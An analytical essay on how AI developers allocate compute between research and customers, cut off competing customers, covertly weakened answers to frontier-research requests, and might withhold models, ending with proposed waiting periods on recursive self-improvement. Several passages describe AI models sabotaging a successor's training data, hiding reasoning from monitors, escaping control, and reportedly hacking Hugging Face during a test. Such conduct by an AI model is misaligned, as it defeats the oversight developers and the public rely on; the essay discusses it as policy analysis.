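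That doesn't directly raise *r*. Suppose AI made every research chip twice as productive. The value of research would become *r* ln(2*x*), which equals *r* ln(2) + *r* ln(*x*). The first term is the same for every *x*, so the developer would be better off but would have no reason to change the split. *r* rises only if *additional* compute becomes more valuable. This could happen if researchers were the bottleneck and chips could now replace them, or if a small lead over rivals became worth more.

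Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This suggests that automation had not yet changed *r* much. But the company also said that more compute was one reason its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, so extra research compute was still valuable to it. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

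Both companies were describing themselves and used different measures, and neither published anything like a value for *r*. The evidence suggests that *r* is rising at Anthropic, but it doesn't show by how much.

A developer divides its compute according to what it thinks research will be worth, so its expectations may matter more than either report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing's core business plan as "closing the loop," or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company that believes that has a strong reason to put research first, even if the speed-up so far is modest.

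AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that the leading company in 2027 will use about 35% of its compute for research experiments and 20% for synthetic data. Serving outsiders takes about 20%, so *r* is four times as large as *s*. That 20% is still more than 20 times the compute used to serve outsiders in 2024. The forecast assumes that AI will take over much of the research, but it shows how customers could get far more capacity even as serving them becomes a minor use of the company's compute.

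### Who waits in a shortage

Compute was scarce for much of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year but still wouldn't meet full demand.

OpenAI gave the clearest public statement of who gets computing power first during an earlier shortage, in August 2025, when demand jumped after it released GPT-5. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X the company's priorities for the next couple of months. Paying ChatGPT users came first and would get more total use than before the launch. API customers came second, up to the capacity OpenAI had already allocated or promised them, which left room for about 30% growth. Improving the free version of ChatGPT came third, and new API demand came last. Altman expected the company to roughly double its compute within five months.

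This list is unusually frank, and its order is reasonable because it puts existing commitments before new ones. A business deciding whether to build on OpenAI's API could see from the list that it might have to wait. But research isn't on the list. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development that year, so Altman ranked only the claims on roughly the other half. He didn't say in the post whether researchers gave up any chips to ease the shortage.

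Anthropic rationed Fable 5 in 2026 mainly through its subscriptions, first with a plan to charge extra after June 22 and later with halved usage limits. Neither measure applied to businesses that paid by the token. A usage limit caps how much a subscriber can do in a given period, and a heavy user who reaches it has to wait, pay more or switch to another model.

Anthropic had a financial reason to let subscribers bear the shortage. They pay a fixed monthly fee, so their extra requests use chips without bringing in more money, while an extra API request pays for itself. Kahn reports that enterprise customers paying by use supplied about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's first-half revenue, roughly 80%. Researchers' requests don't bring in money either, but Anthropic published no comparable limit on them.

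Large customers can run short as well. Around March 2026, Google began to limit how much Meta could use its Gemini models, because Meta wanted more capacity than Google could supply. The *Financial Times* first reported this in June, and TMTPost's *AI大厂，正在互相设防* (2026) summarizes that report and one from Reuters. The shortage delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, and Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently. The shortage also affected Google's other customers, but less.

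Google was apparently willing to sell Meta the computing power but didn't have enough, and a customer with an exceptionally large order would probably have lost the most under any allocation rule. Although Meta trains models that compete with Gemini, the reporting doesn't support the suspicion that Google was holding back a rival. Figures on how much capacity Google's own researchers and products gave up in the same months would help to settle the question, but Google hasn't published them.

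Anthropic has the same concern as a customer, because it rents most of its chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell their own AI products. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs."

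## When do a developer's interests conflict with its customers'?

Many of Anthropic's customers have the same worry about Anthropic that Anthropic has about its cloud suppliers. For example, a company may build its coding tool on Claude while Anthropic sells a coding tool of its own.

A developer that wants to beat a customer has a conflict of interest only if it also owes that customer something. Like other sellers, AI developers owe customers the service they bought and an honest description of it, but usually not loyalty.

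Some customer complaints are about harms, and others are only about disadvantages. Suppose a flour mill opens its own bakery. If the mill bakes better bread, the bakeries that buy its flour are at a disadvantage and may even close, but the mill hasn't wronged them. If it breaks a contract to deliver flour, or quietly sells them a poorer grade than the label states, it has harmed them.

### Customers that only buy

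An insurer that uses Claude to summarize claims competes with Anthropic only for compute. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025, as ConductAtlas summarizes them, give the insurer some protection, because customers own their outputs and Anthropic may not train models on their content. But the terms also let Anthropic suspend or end customers' access without liability for the interruption. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows it to "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access even if it only suspects a violation.

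Some contracts for online services guarantee a service level, such as a minimum speed or a maximum amount of downtime. A developer that lets its service fall below a guaranteed speed has broken a promise. Without a guarantee, the customer has little more than an expectation that the service will stay as good as it was. A developer can also make a public commitment, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when Altman said it would put existing API commitments ahead of new demand.

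A developer can save computing power by shortening the model's reasoning or lowering usage limits for some customers, then use the freed chips for research or for customers who pay more. Subscribers are especially exposed to this because they pay the same flat fee even when they get less.

In April 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users complained that the model's performance had declined. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports these complaints, along with speculation about Anthropic's motives and its ability to serve its newest customers. Ten days later, Fortune (2026) reported that several users had canceled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, "unusable for complex engineering tasks." *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) later traced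 the complaints to changes that Anthropic had quietly made to the tool.

If those changes made a paid tool noticeably worse without warning, they harmed customers, whatever the reason for them. But the complaints don't show that Anthropic made the changes to free chips for its researchers. Users would see much the same thing if a company had damaged its own product by mistake.

*Fortune* cites a report that Anthropic also moved enterprise customers to consumption-based pricing that spring, which one analyst estimated could triple costs for heavy users. That is a serious disadvantage for those customers, but they can see the new price and decide whether to pay it, whereas someone who gets a weaker model at the old price can't make that decision.

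A developer mostly shares the interests of customers who only buy from it. It wants them satisfied enough to stay, and it doesn't gain if their businesses do badly. Their interests conflict more when compute is scarce or when customers can't tell how good the service is.

### Customers whose products compete with the developer's

A startup that makes a coding assistant usually doesn't train its own model. It pays another company for each request to that company's model, and it needs access every day. In February 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Code, which competed with Cursor, a coding tool that then ran largely on Anthropic's models. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot came to hold roughly equal shares of the AI coding tool market, totaling more than 70%.

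Anthropic's terms give these customers very little security. The terms forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service," and they give the training of rival AI models as one example. Anthropic's contract for schools contains the same clause. Brookings also quotes Google's terms, which bar customers from using its services "to develop models that compete with the Services," and OpenAI's, which forbid using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI."

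The wording Brookings quotes from Google's and OpenAI's policies covers only rival models, although Brookings treats both policies, along with Anthropic's, as permission to disconnect rival applications. Anthropic's clause is broader and, read literally, could cover any company that uses Claude in a coding tool, including some of Anthropic's largest customers. Anthropic has sold to such companies anyway, so the safety of a customer's access depends on how Anthropic chooses to enforce the clause, which the customer can't tell from the contract.

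In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf, another coding assistant, for $3 billion, Anthropic cut nearly all the capacity for older Claude models that it supplied directly to Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. The American Bazaar reports that even before the cut, Windsurf got no direct access to the new Claude 4 models on launch day, while the coding tools Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin seemed to have it.

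Mohan said that Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity. Anthropic replied that it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships," according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. A few days later, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said more bluntly that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," and confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason for the cut. He also mentioned limited computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*.

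Compute was probably scarce, but scarcity doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access in particular. Windsurf's users could still use Claude Sonnet 4 with their own API keys, so some of their requests would have kept using the same capacity.

Brookings suggests a third motive. Anthropic was building up Claude Code, which competed with Windsurf for the same programmers and businesses. That may have made the decision easier, but Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot also competed with Claude Code, and they seemed to get Claude 4 at launch. OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf and not the others, so Kaplan's explanation fits the evidence better.

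Nothing in these accounts shows that Anthropic broke its contract. But a company can't rebuild a product around another model in five days, and Windsurf's customers had done nothing to cause this. Windsurf quickly found other suppliers for the older Claude models, which limited the damage, but it had none for Claude 4.

OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor in 2026, but gave much more notice. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had bought Cursor. On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract that supplied Cursor with OpenAI's models, and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave the company a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and that it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for.

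OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It pointed out that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, now part of SpaceX, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. These are reasonable grounds for distrust. OpenAI also gains from the decision, because SpaceX now competes with its models and its coding tool, Codex.

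Cursor's users had 76 days to adjust to losing the OpenAI models they already had, but OpenAI refused to provide Cursor with future models, including Astra, which was about to come out. So even during the notice period, a programmer who wanted OpenAI's newest model would have to leave Cursor.

SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, also has a conflict of interest. In May, before the purchase was certain, Ramzanali and Wheeler warned in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026) that Cursor and xAI would have an incentive to favor each other once they had the same owner. When OpenAI gave notice, Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026). Programmers had used Cursor partly because it let them choose among several developers' models, and they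 now have reason to wonder whether it will recommend its owner's models over better ones.

Both cutoffs followed news that a rival model developer was buying the customer. Anthropic and OpenAI had each supplied coding tools that competed with their own while those tools were independent. A startup that competes with its supplier may therefore be more likely to lose access because a rival developer is buying it than because it is succeeding, though Anthropic's terms would allow it to be stricter with independent competitors.

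A supplier can also harm a customer's business without cutting off its access. In February 2026, Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in the information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell sharply. Brookings considers the reaction probably excessive, since most law firms will still want an outside vendor to check software they depend on. But RELX and Thomson Reuters now have to compete with a firm whose models they may want to build on.

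Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners weeks before it launched Claude Design, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, which draws on reporting by The Information. Just before the launch, Anthropic added so many features that the tool competed directly with their own products. Figma withdrew from the partnership, and Anthropic's product chief, Mike Krieger, left Figma's board. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said that Anthropic had been "not consistently candid in their communications."

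Canva is at a disadvantage because its model supplier now sells a design tool, but that alone is ordinary competition. If Anthropic misled either company about what it was going to launch, it harmed them, because they may have shared plans or lent their names based on a false understanding. However, the published account is secondhand, and product plans often change late.

Krieger's seat on Figma's board is the clearest conflict of interest in any of these cases. Directors have a fiduciary duty to their company, so while he was on the board he owed Figma a loyalty that Anthropic, as a supplier, did not. Directors usually end such a conflict by resigning, though they still know what they learned on the board.

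Customers that compete with a developer also worry about what it learns from them. A developer that sees requests from thousands of businesses can find out which uses of AI are growing fastest. The ban on training models with customers' content wouldn't necessarily stop it from using sales figures to choose which market to enter next. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar developers from using customers' data to build copycat products.

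### Customers that build AI models

Developers promise the least to customers that train their own models, since the developers' terms forbid the use these customers would value most. Developers also have the most to gain from restricting these customers. A rival that uses Claude to design a better training system could later take business from Anthropic in every market.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, saying OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. According to Brookings, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models in coding, writing and safety. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor to speed up its own development.

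The companies concerned could see these restrictions, but Anthropic meant the one in Claude Fable 5 to be invisible. When the model launched on June 9, 2026, a paragraph in its 319-page system card described new safeguards against requests for help with frontier AI development. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Users would not know when this happened, unlike with the cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

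Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. According to that passage, Anthropic could modify the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it ran (using "steering vectors"), or change the model's behavior with a small amount of extra training. With each method, the user would get an answer that looked normal. Anthropic's revised system card says that early prototypes of the safeguards had caused repeated reasoning failures in the model.

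In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Few customers would be affected, but the safeguards could affect a large share of their work. If those organizations made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would weaken the responses to about 30% of their requests. AI companies probably send much more traffic than average, so the true share would be lower.

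AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and builds open models, said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field, and that the policy seemed designed more to protect Anthropic's position than to improve safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage." Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic allowed itself to use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He argued that this would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the frontier from advancing.

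Anthropic reversed the policy almost at once. By June 10, it had told reporters that it would make the safeguards visible, and it apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff." It kept the restriction on AI development itself.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic could release the model sooner.

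This engineering reason is coherent and may well be the real one, but it only shows that hiding the safeguard was convenient for Anthropic. Anthropic made its cybersecurity and biology safeguards visible from the start, even though attackers can probe those too. The revised system card presents the restriction as a safety measure, but its model welfare section calls the original version "competitive use safeguards." Anthropic probably had both safety and competitive motives.

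Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, even if its motive is partly competitive, and that the serious mistake was hiding the refusal. That seems right. A company that breaks the terms has little ground to complain about a refusal. But classifiers make mistakes, and a hidden one can weaken answers for a researcher who has broken no rule. That researcher might test a good idea, get poor results, and drop it without suspecting that the model was at fault. The customer would also have paid full price for Fable 5 while getting work that Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

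This is the best-documented case of hidden weakening, and outsiders learned about it because Anthropic published it. Restricted access is much better documented. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, the customer noticed immediately, both companies explained themselves, and journalists could compare their accounts. A user who suspects hidden weakening has only a disappointing answer as evidence, and that could also come from a bad prompt, a software error or chance. So we can't infer much about how common hidden weakening is from the small number of confirmed cases. The complaints about Claude Code show how hard it is to prove a motive, even when many people suspect one.

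### Can a model become too valuable to sell?

So far, developers have mostly sold their strong models, with restrictions on particular uses and users. Some observers expect them to stop. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in April 2026 that it was "only a matter of time" before the most powerful models were available only to the companies that make them, while everyone else got smaller, distilled versions. Casado invests in Cursor and sits on its board, so he has a stake in the question.

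Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that one or two developers could sell access to their models at a high markup if they had a long lead. But five, six or seven companies may now reach the frontier, so competition will push down the price, and more of the profit will go to whoever makes the best products with the models. Instead of selling access to its best model, a developer with a narrow lead could use it to build and sell products that its customers can't match with the previous generation of models.

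Suppose a developer makes $10 billion a year in profit from its API, then keeps its newest model for its own products and continues to sell the previous one. If a rival sells a better model than that one, customers who account for 40% of the API profit might leave, and the developer's own products would have to earn at least $4 billion more a year to make up for it. If no rival does, the developer might lose only 5% of the profit, and its products would have to earn only $500 million more.

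The example shows a weakness in the argument. Big Technology expects developers to withhold models when their lead is narrow, but that is also when customers can most easily switch to a competitor and when the lead gives the developer's own products only a brief advantage. The argument can still work if competition has already made API sales barely profitable, because withholding a model then loses the developer little profit, despite the large loss of revenue.

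A chip shortage makes withholding more attractive. If an hour of computing time earns $10 of profit from API customers and $15 from the developer's own products, the developer gains by moving that hour to its products, even if it doesn't care about keeping the model exclusive.

API revenue is the strongest practical reason for a developer to keep selling access to its best models. Businesses that pay by use supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and a company that has just gone public would struggle to explain putting that money at risk. Big Technology concedes that withholding the best models would probably destroy a developer's API business. It also quotes Sam Altman rejecting the idea. He said of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," and called concentrated power over AI terrifying. This public statement of intent doesn't give customers a contractual right to any particular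 model.

Competition helps customers as long as at least one good supplier will sell to them. In March 2026, Brookings judged the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google equally capable for coding, so a company that lost access to one could switch to another. It also mentioned Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, as a cheaper fallback. But the three American companies held almost 90% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, and all of them were building business applications. If all three favored their own products, customers would have far fewer alternatives.

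Events since then mostly count against the prediction. On November 9, Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to all users at $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, 20% less than Fable 5 had cost in June. A company that had decided its best models were too valuable to sell would be unlikely to cut the price. But the release doesn't show what Anthropic will do with the stronger models it has kept internal. Within weeks, people at both Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly debating whether to release future ones at all.

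A firm is normally free to use its own inventions first. Ramzanali and Wheeler, who favor neutrality rules for AI models, accept that developers may build applications and object only when developers use their control of the model against rivals. American law is more permissive, since even a company with monopoly power may often refuse to deal with a competitor, according to Brookings.

A developer that openly keeps its best model for itself puts its customers at a disadvantage, possibly a severe one, but doesn't necessarily break a promise to them. It would harm them if it had contracted to supply its newest models and held one back, or if it told them they were buying its best model while it used a better one to compete with them.

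## What does the public gain or lose when the strongest models stay inside?

Most people have no contract with Anthropic or OpenAI, so the companies can't break a promise to them, but their decisions can still harm these people. If a criminal uses a released model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even if none of them has ever used AI. They could also suffer if an unreleased model helped build a successor that nobody could control.

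The public's interest therefore differs from the customer's. A bank that pays for Claude wants the new model soon, and if Anthropic delays it, the bank can buy from someone else. People who aren't customers can't avoid the harm a dangerous model might do by changing suppliers, and they may be better off if the bank waits. But they need to know what the strongest models can do, even if they never intend to use one.

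Tort law gives these people some protection because they can claim compensation even from a company they have never dealt with. Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying a new AI law shouldn't excuse them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, but says that liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, and a victim would struggle to prove what an unreleased model had done.

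### Power, scrutiny and surprise

The most serious harm critics warn of is that the leading developer could become far more powerful than anyone else. Stix and colleagues explained in April 2025 why such a company might sell less and less. AI researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers. If a model could do their job, a company with hundreds of researchers might have the equivalent of tens of millions, and its income from selling models would soon look small next to the value of their research. It would then lose little by keeping the model from its rivals.

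The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), that release is becoming more trouble for the developer. He points out that a company has to build classifiers and user interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for jobs such as designing slides, none of which helps its researchers. If each new model also puts more office workers out of a job, the company may fear a political reaction that it could avoid by keeping the model to itself.

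Patel also cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, in a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). The letter puts Anthropic's own use at roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. This is an outsider's estimate, and a company can use its models heavily while still selling them to everyone. But we'd expect such an increase if internal research were becoming the more valuable use.

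A company with a six-week lead might write software faster or find a drug before its competitors, but it couldn't overrule a government. The scenario that worries Stix and colleagues requires the lead to compound, with each internal model speeding up work on the next, until the company has enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside notices.

Competition makes it harder for any one company to gain power by keeping its best models inside. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Competition protects the public less, because three or four companies could all keep their best models inside, and a small industry would then hold the power instead of a single firm.

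The public also loses out because fewer people look for faults in a model that stays inside. Stix and colleagues expect developers to test internal models less thoroughly than public ones, and to learn about many problems only when something goes wrong during internal use. A company has more reason to fix a fault that would embarrass it in front of customers.

In 2026, OpenAI took months to discover that models in training had access to what was in effect a shared message board, according to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The company found out only after its models had hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

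This is good evidence that developers can miss serious faults in their internal models, but weaker evidence that release would have helped. The message board was part of OpenAI's training setup, which customers never see. OpenAI needed someone to watch its systems more closely to find the board sooner.

Outside evaluators can do some of this without a public release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators can examine things that customers can't, but they need the company's permission. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic also commissioned the METR report that it redacted. Once a model is public, researchers whom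 Anthropic would never invite can test it and publish the results.

The public may also not see what is coming. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR's report to compare Anthropic's best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by an average of about 5 points on a capability index, or 5.4 after accounting for the time when Fable 5 was unavailable. It is hard to say what a point means in practice, but schools, employers and governments mostly plan around the models they can use, so for much of that time they were planning around weaker ones.

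Announcements can close part of this gap. Everyone could learn about the Riemann proof without having the model that produced it. But a tax accountant learned very little from the proof about what the model could do in tax accounting, and she'd learn much more by giving it a client's return.

### What keeping a model inside prevents

The best reason to withhold a model is that some outsiders would misuse it. Suppose one person in a million would seriously try to get a model's help with a biological weapon. Fifty million users would include about 50 such people, and one of them might get around the safeguards. A group of 5,000 employees would have about a 1 in 200 chance of including even one, before any vetting.

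In its latest restriction, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Amodei disclosed the pause in November 2026 and explained, as Johnson quotes him, that the classifiers meant to catch misuse "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

Keeping a model inside also makes it harder to copy. A rival with an account can collect a model's answers in bulk and train a copy on them, which is called distillation. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) quotes and criticizes Anthropic's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations." Iaso mainly objects that Anthropic's wider policy amounts to a ban on open models, although Anthropic says it has never advocated one.

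Copies of a model may lack the original's safeguards, which makes misuse easier. But they also make AI cheaper and prevent one company from controlling it, so a policy against copying protects Anthropic's business more clearly than it protects the public.

Withholding a model does little to prevent theft, because the weights sit on servers whether or not the model is on sale. Serving customers through several cloud companies may put copies in more places, but a foreign intelligence service could also steal a model that only employees use. Stix and colleagues also mention insider threats, such as a rogue employee who plants a hidden flaw in the next model during training.

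Finally, a delay gives the developer time to build safeguards. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a model that imitates people's voices, in late 2022 and didn't make it available until early 2024. Stix and colleagues praise the company for using an early version to do safety research and design safeguards.

The public benefits from a delay for safety only if the company does the safety work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. But a company could announce a delay for safety and spend most of it using the model to get further ahead.

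### The waiting period

Amodei's proposed law would limit that use. He uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for a wide range of activities. Developers have used AI for years to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters training data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without people intervening or understanding the process. He thinks AI may be able to do this soon and that no company should let it.

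To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer couldn't use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. He also wants the government to be able to block internal training, internal deployment and public releases if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public.

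Anthropic's own experiment is a much shorter version that lasts 14 days from when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. The company announced several other delays at about the same time, and they are easy to confuse. For example, Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, while Nolan and Lotz report that Anthropic postponed its training.

| Anthropic's measure | What it delays | For how long |
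|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until misuse classifiers improve |
| Limited internal deployment | Full staff use of one frontier model | During further testing and work on controls |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. But the estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues, so its staff can keep running experiments and start the postponed training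 with better methods. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because six weeks may shrink a company's lead over a rival while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement.

The group expects more from the waiting periods, provided that they apply throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
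|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians, and they are very uncertain. Lifland also assumes that the longer period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

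Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait for each generation would delay that AI's arrival by 84 days. He considers even this optimistic, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits.

It's possible to correct for that. Suppose that researchers make progress at speed *v* with the old model and at a higher speed *u* with the new one. During a wait of *W* days they keep working with the old model, so the wait costs them

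*W*(1 − *v*/*u*) days.

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, people who have to wait for it lose a third of the waiting time. A 14-day wait then sets them back less than five days. Over six generations, they lose 28 days in total instead of Häggström's 84, and with waits of 60 to 90 days per generation they would lose four to six months. This is close to the AI Futures Project's estimates for white-collar work, but partly by luck, since the 1.5 and the six generations are both guesses.

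By the same formula, if a new model made research four times as fast, a waiting period would set the company's research back by three-quarters of the period's length. The rule therefore causes little delay while models are only modestly useful to researchers, but much more if self-improvement accelerates sharply.

Häggström's stronger objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors must do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei thinks Anthropic can improve the whole industry by example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top." He tells new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in them. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also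 accelerates the field.

Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but not the strategy. Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Setting an example also may not be enough. A 14-day wait is a small burden on Anthropic, so a rival could copy it without slowing down much. But if Anthropic waited 90 days, a rival that didn't could gain a month or more on it with each model.

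### If a model is too dangerous to release

Patel supports the waiting period but would add the condition that a developer can't use a model to build its successor until the model has been public for at least 90 days. Brinton had proposed a similar rule a week earlier that would let developers use only publicly released models for internal research.

Patel's version would still let the developer first take the time to make the model honest and build safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The public version could also refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to improve their own models. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its research only if Fable was also available to the public.

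Patel defends the rule against people who say the best models are too dangerous ever to release. He argues that a company that doesn't trust its model with the public shouldn't trust it to build a successor, which is the most dangerous use of all. He compares such a company to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. He also argues that the problems a developer must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before self-improvement.

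That last claim is too strong. Misuse requires a malicious person, but a model can misbehave without one. A model might never act against its developer's wishes but still explain how to make a virus more dangerous if a user disguises the question well enough. That model would be unsafe to release to 50 million people but fairly safe for a few thousand engineers who want help with training code. Another model might refuse every question about viruses and still sabotage its successor's training data.

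The safeguards differ accordingly.

| Danger | Main safeguards | Does keeping the model inside help? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders misuse the model | Refusals, classifiers, vetting of users | Yes, a great deal |
| A rival copies it from its answers | Limits on use, detection of bulk collection | Yes |
| Someone steals the weights | Computer security, checks on staff | Slightly |
| The model sabotages research or escapes control | Alignment training, monitoring, limited permissions | No |

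Patel's better argument is that if a developer's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to notice a group of AI agents planting weaknesses in the company's own systems. This is convincing if the monitors fail because the model hides its reasoning, as the most advanced internal models reportedly do, but less so if they fail because a clever user disguised a dangerous question as homework. Inside the company, the developer can also record everything the model does and withhold permissions that a paying customer would expect.

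So a model can be unsafe for the public but acceptable for research. Patel's rule would still forbid the research, and the public would lose any benefits from it. That loss may be justified, since the rule is partly meant to slow self-improvement, and a failure in self-improvement could be far worse than a case of misuse. But this argument supports caution about self-improvement in general, and it doesn't show that public release is the right test.

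Patel also expects 90 days of public use to help developers improve alignment. Millions of users would find faults that a few thousand employees had missed. AdamYedidia, who found the essay largely persuasive, doubts that a public period without incident would be strong evidence that a model is safe for self-improvement. This doubt is reasonable because the public would be using a filtered version that might refuse AI research, while the developer's staff used a less restricted one with access to training systems. The message board at OpenAI could have gone unnoticed however long the public used its version without incident.

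The rule could also make developers release models too early. Suppose it takes 60 days to build good safeguards for the public. Under Patel's rule, a company that cuts this to 30 can start using the model for research a month sooner. Competition already creates some pressure to hurry, and the rule would add to it because delaying the release would also delay the company's own research. The same pressure might lead companies to hire more people to work on safeguards, which would be a gain, but someone independent would have to check that the safeguards were good enough.

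### What customers would get

The two rules affect customers very differently, even though they look similar from inside a laboratory. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0 and needs 60 days to prepare it for release.

| Rule | Research on the successor can start | Customers get the model |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Day 0 | Day 60, or never |
| 14-day wait | Day 14 | Day 60, or never |
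| 90-day wait | Day 90 | Day 60, or never |
| Public release for 90 days first | Day 150, or never if the company doesn't release it | Day 60, or never |

If the only rule is a waiting period, a developer can keep a model inside permanently and start using it for research after 90 days. Customers gain nothing directly, although the developer has slightly less reason to hold the model back while its own researchers can't use it yet. Under Patel's rule, a developer can still withhold a model, but it can't use an unreleased model to build the next one, which gives it a reason to release the model.

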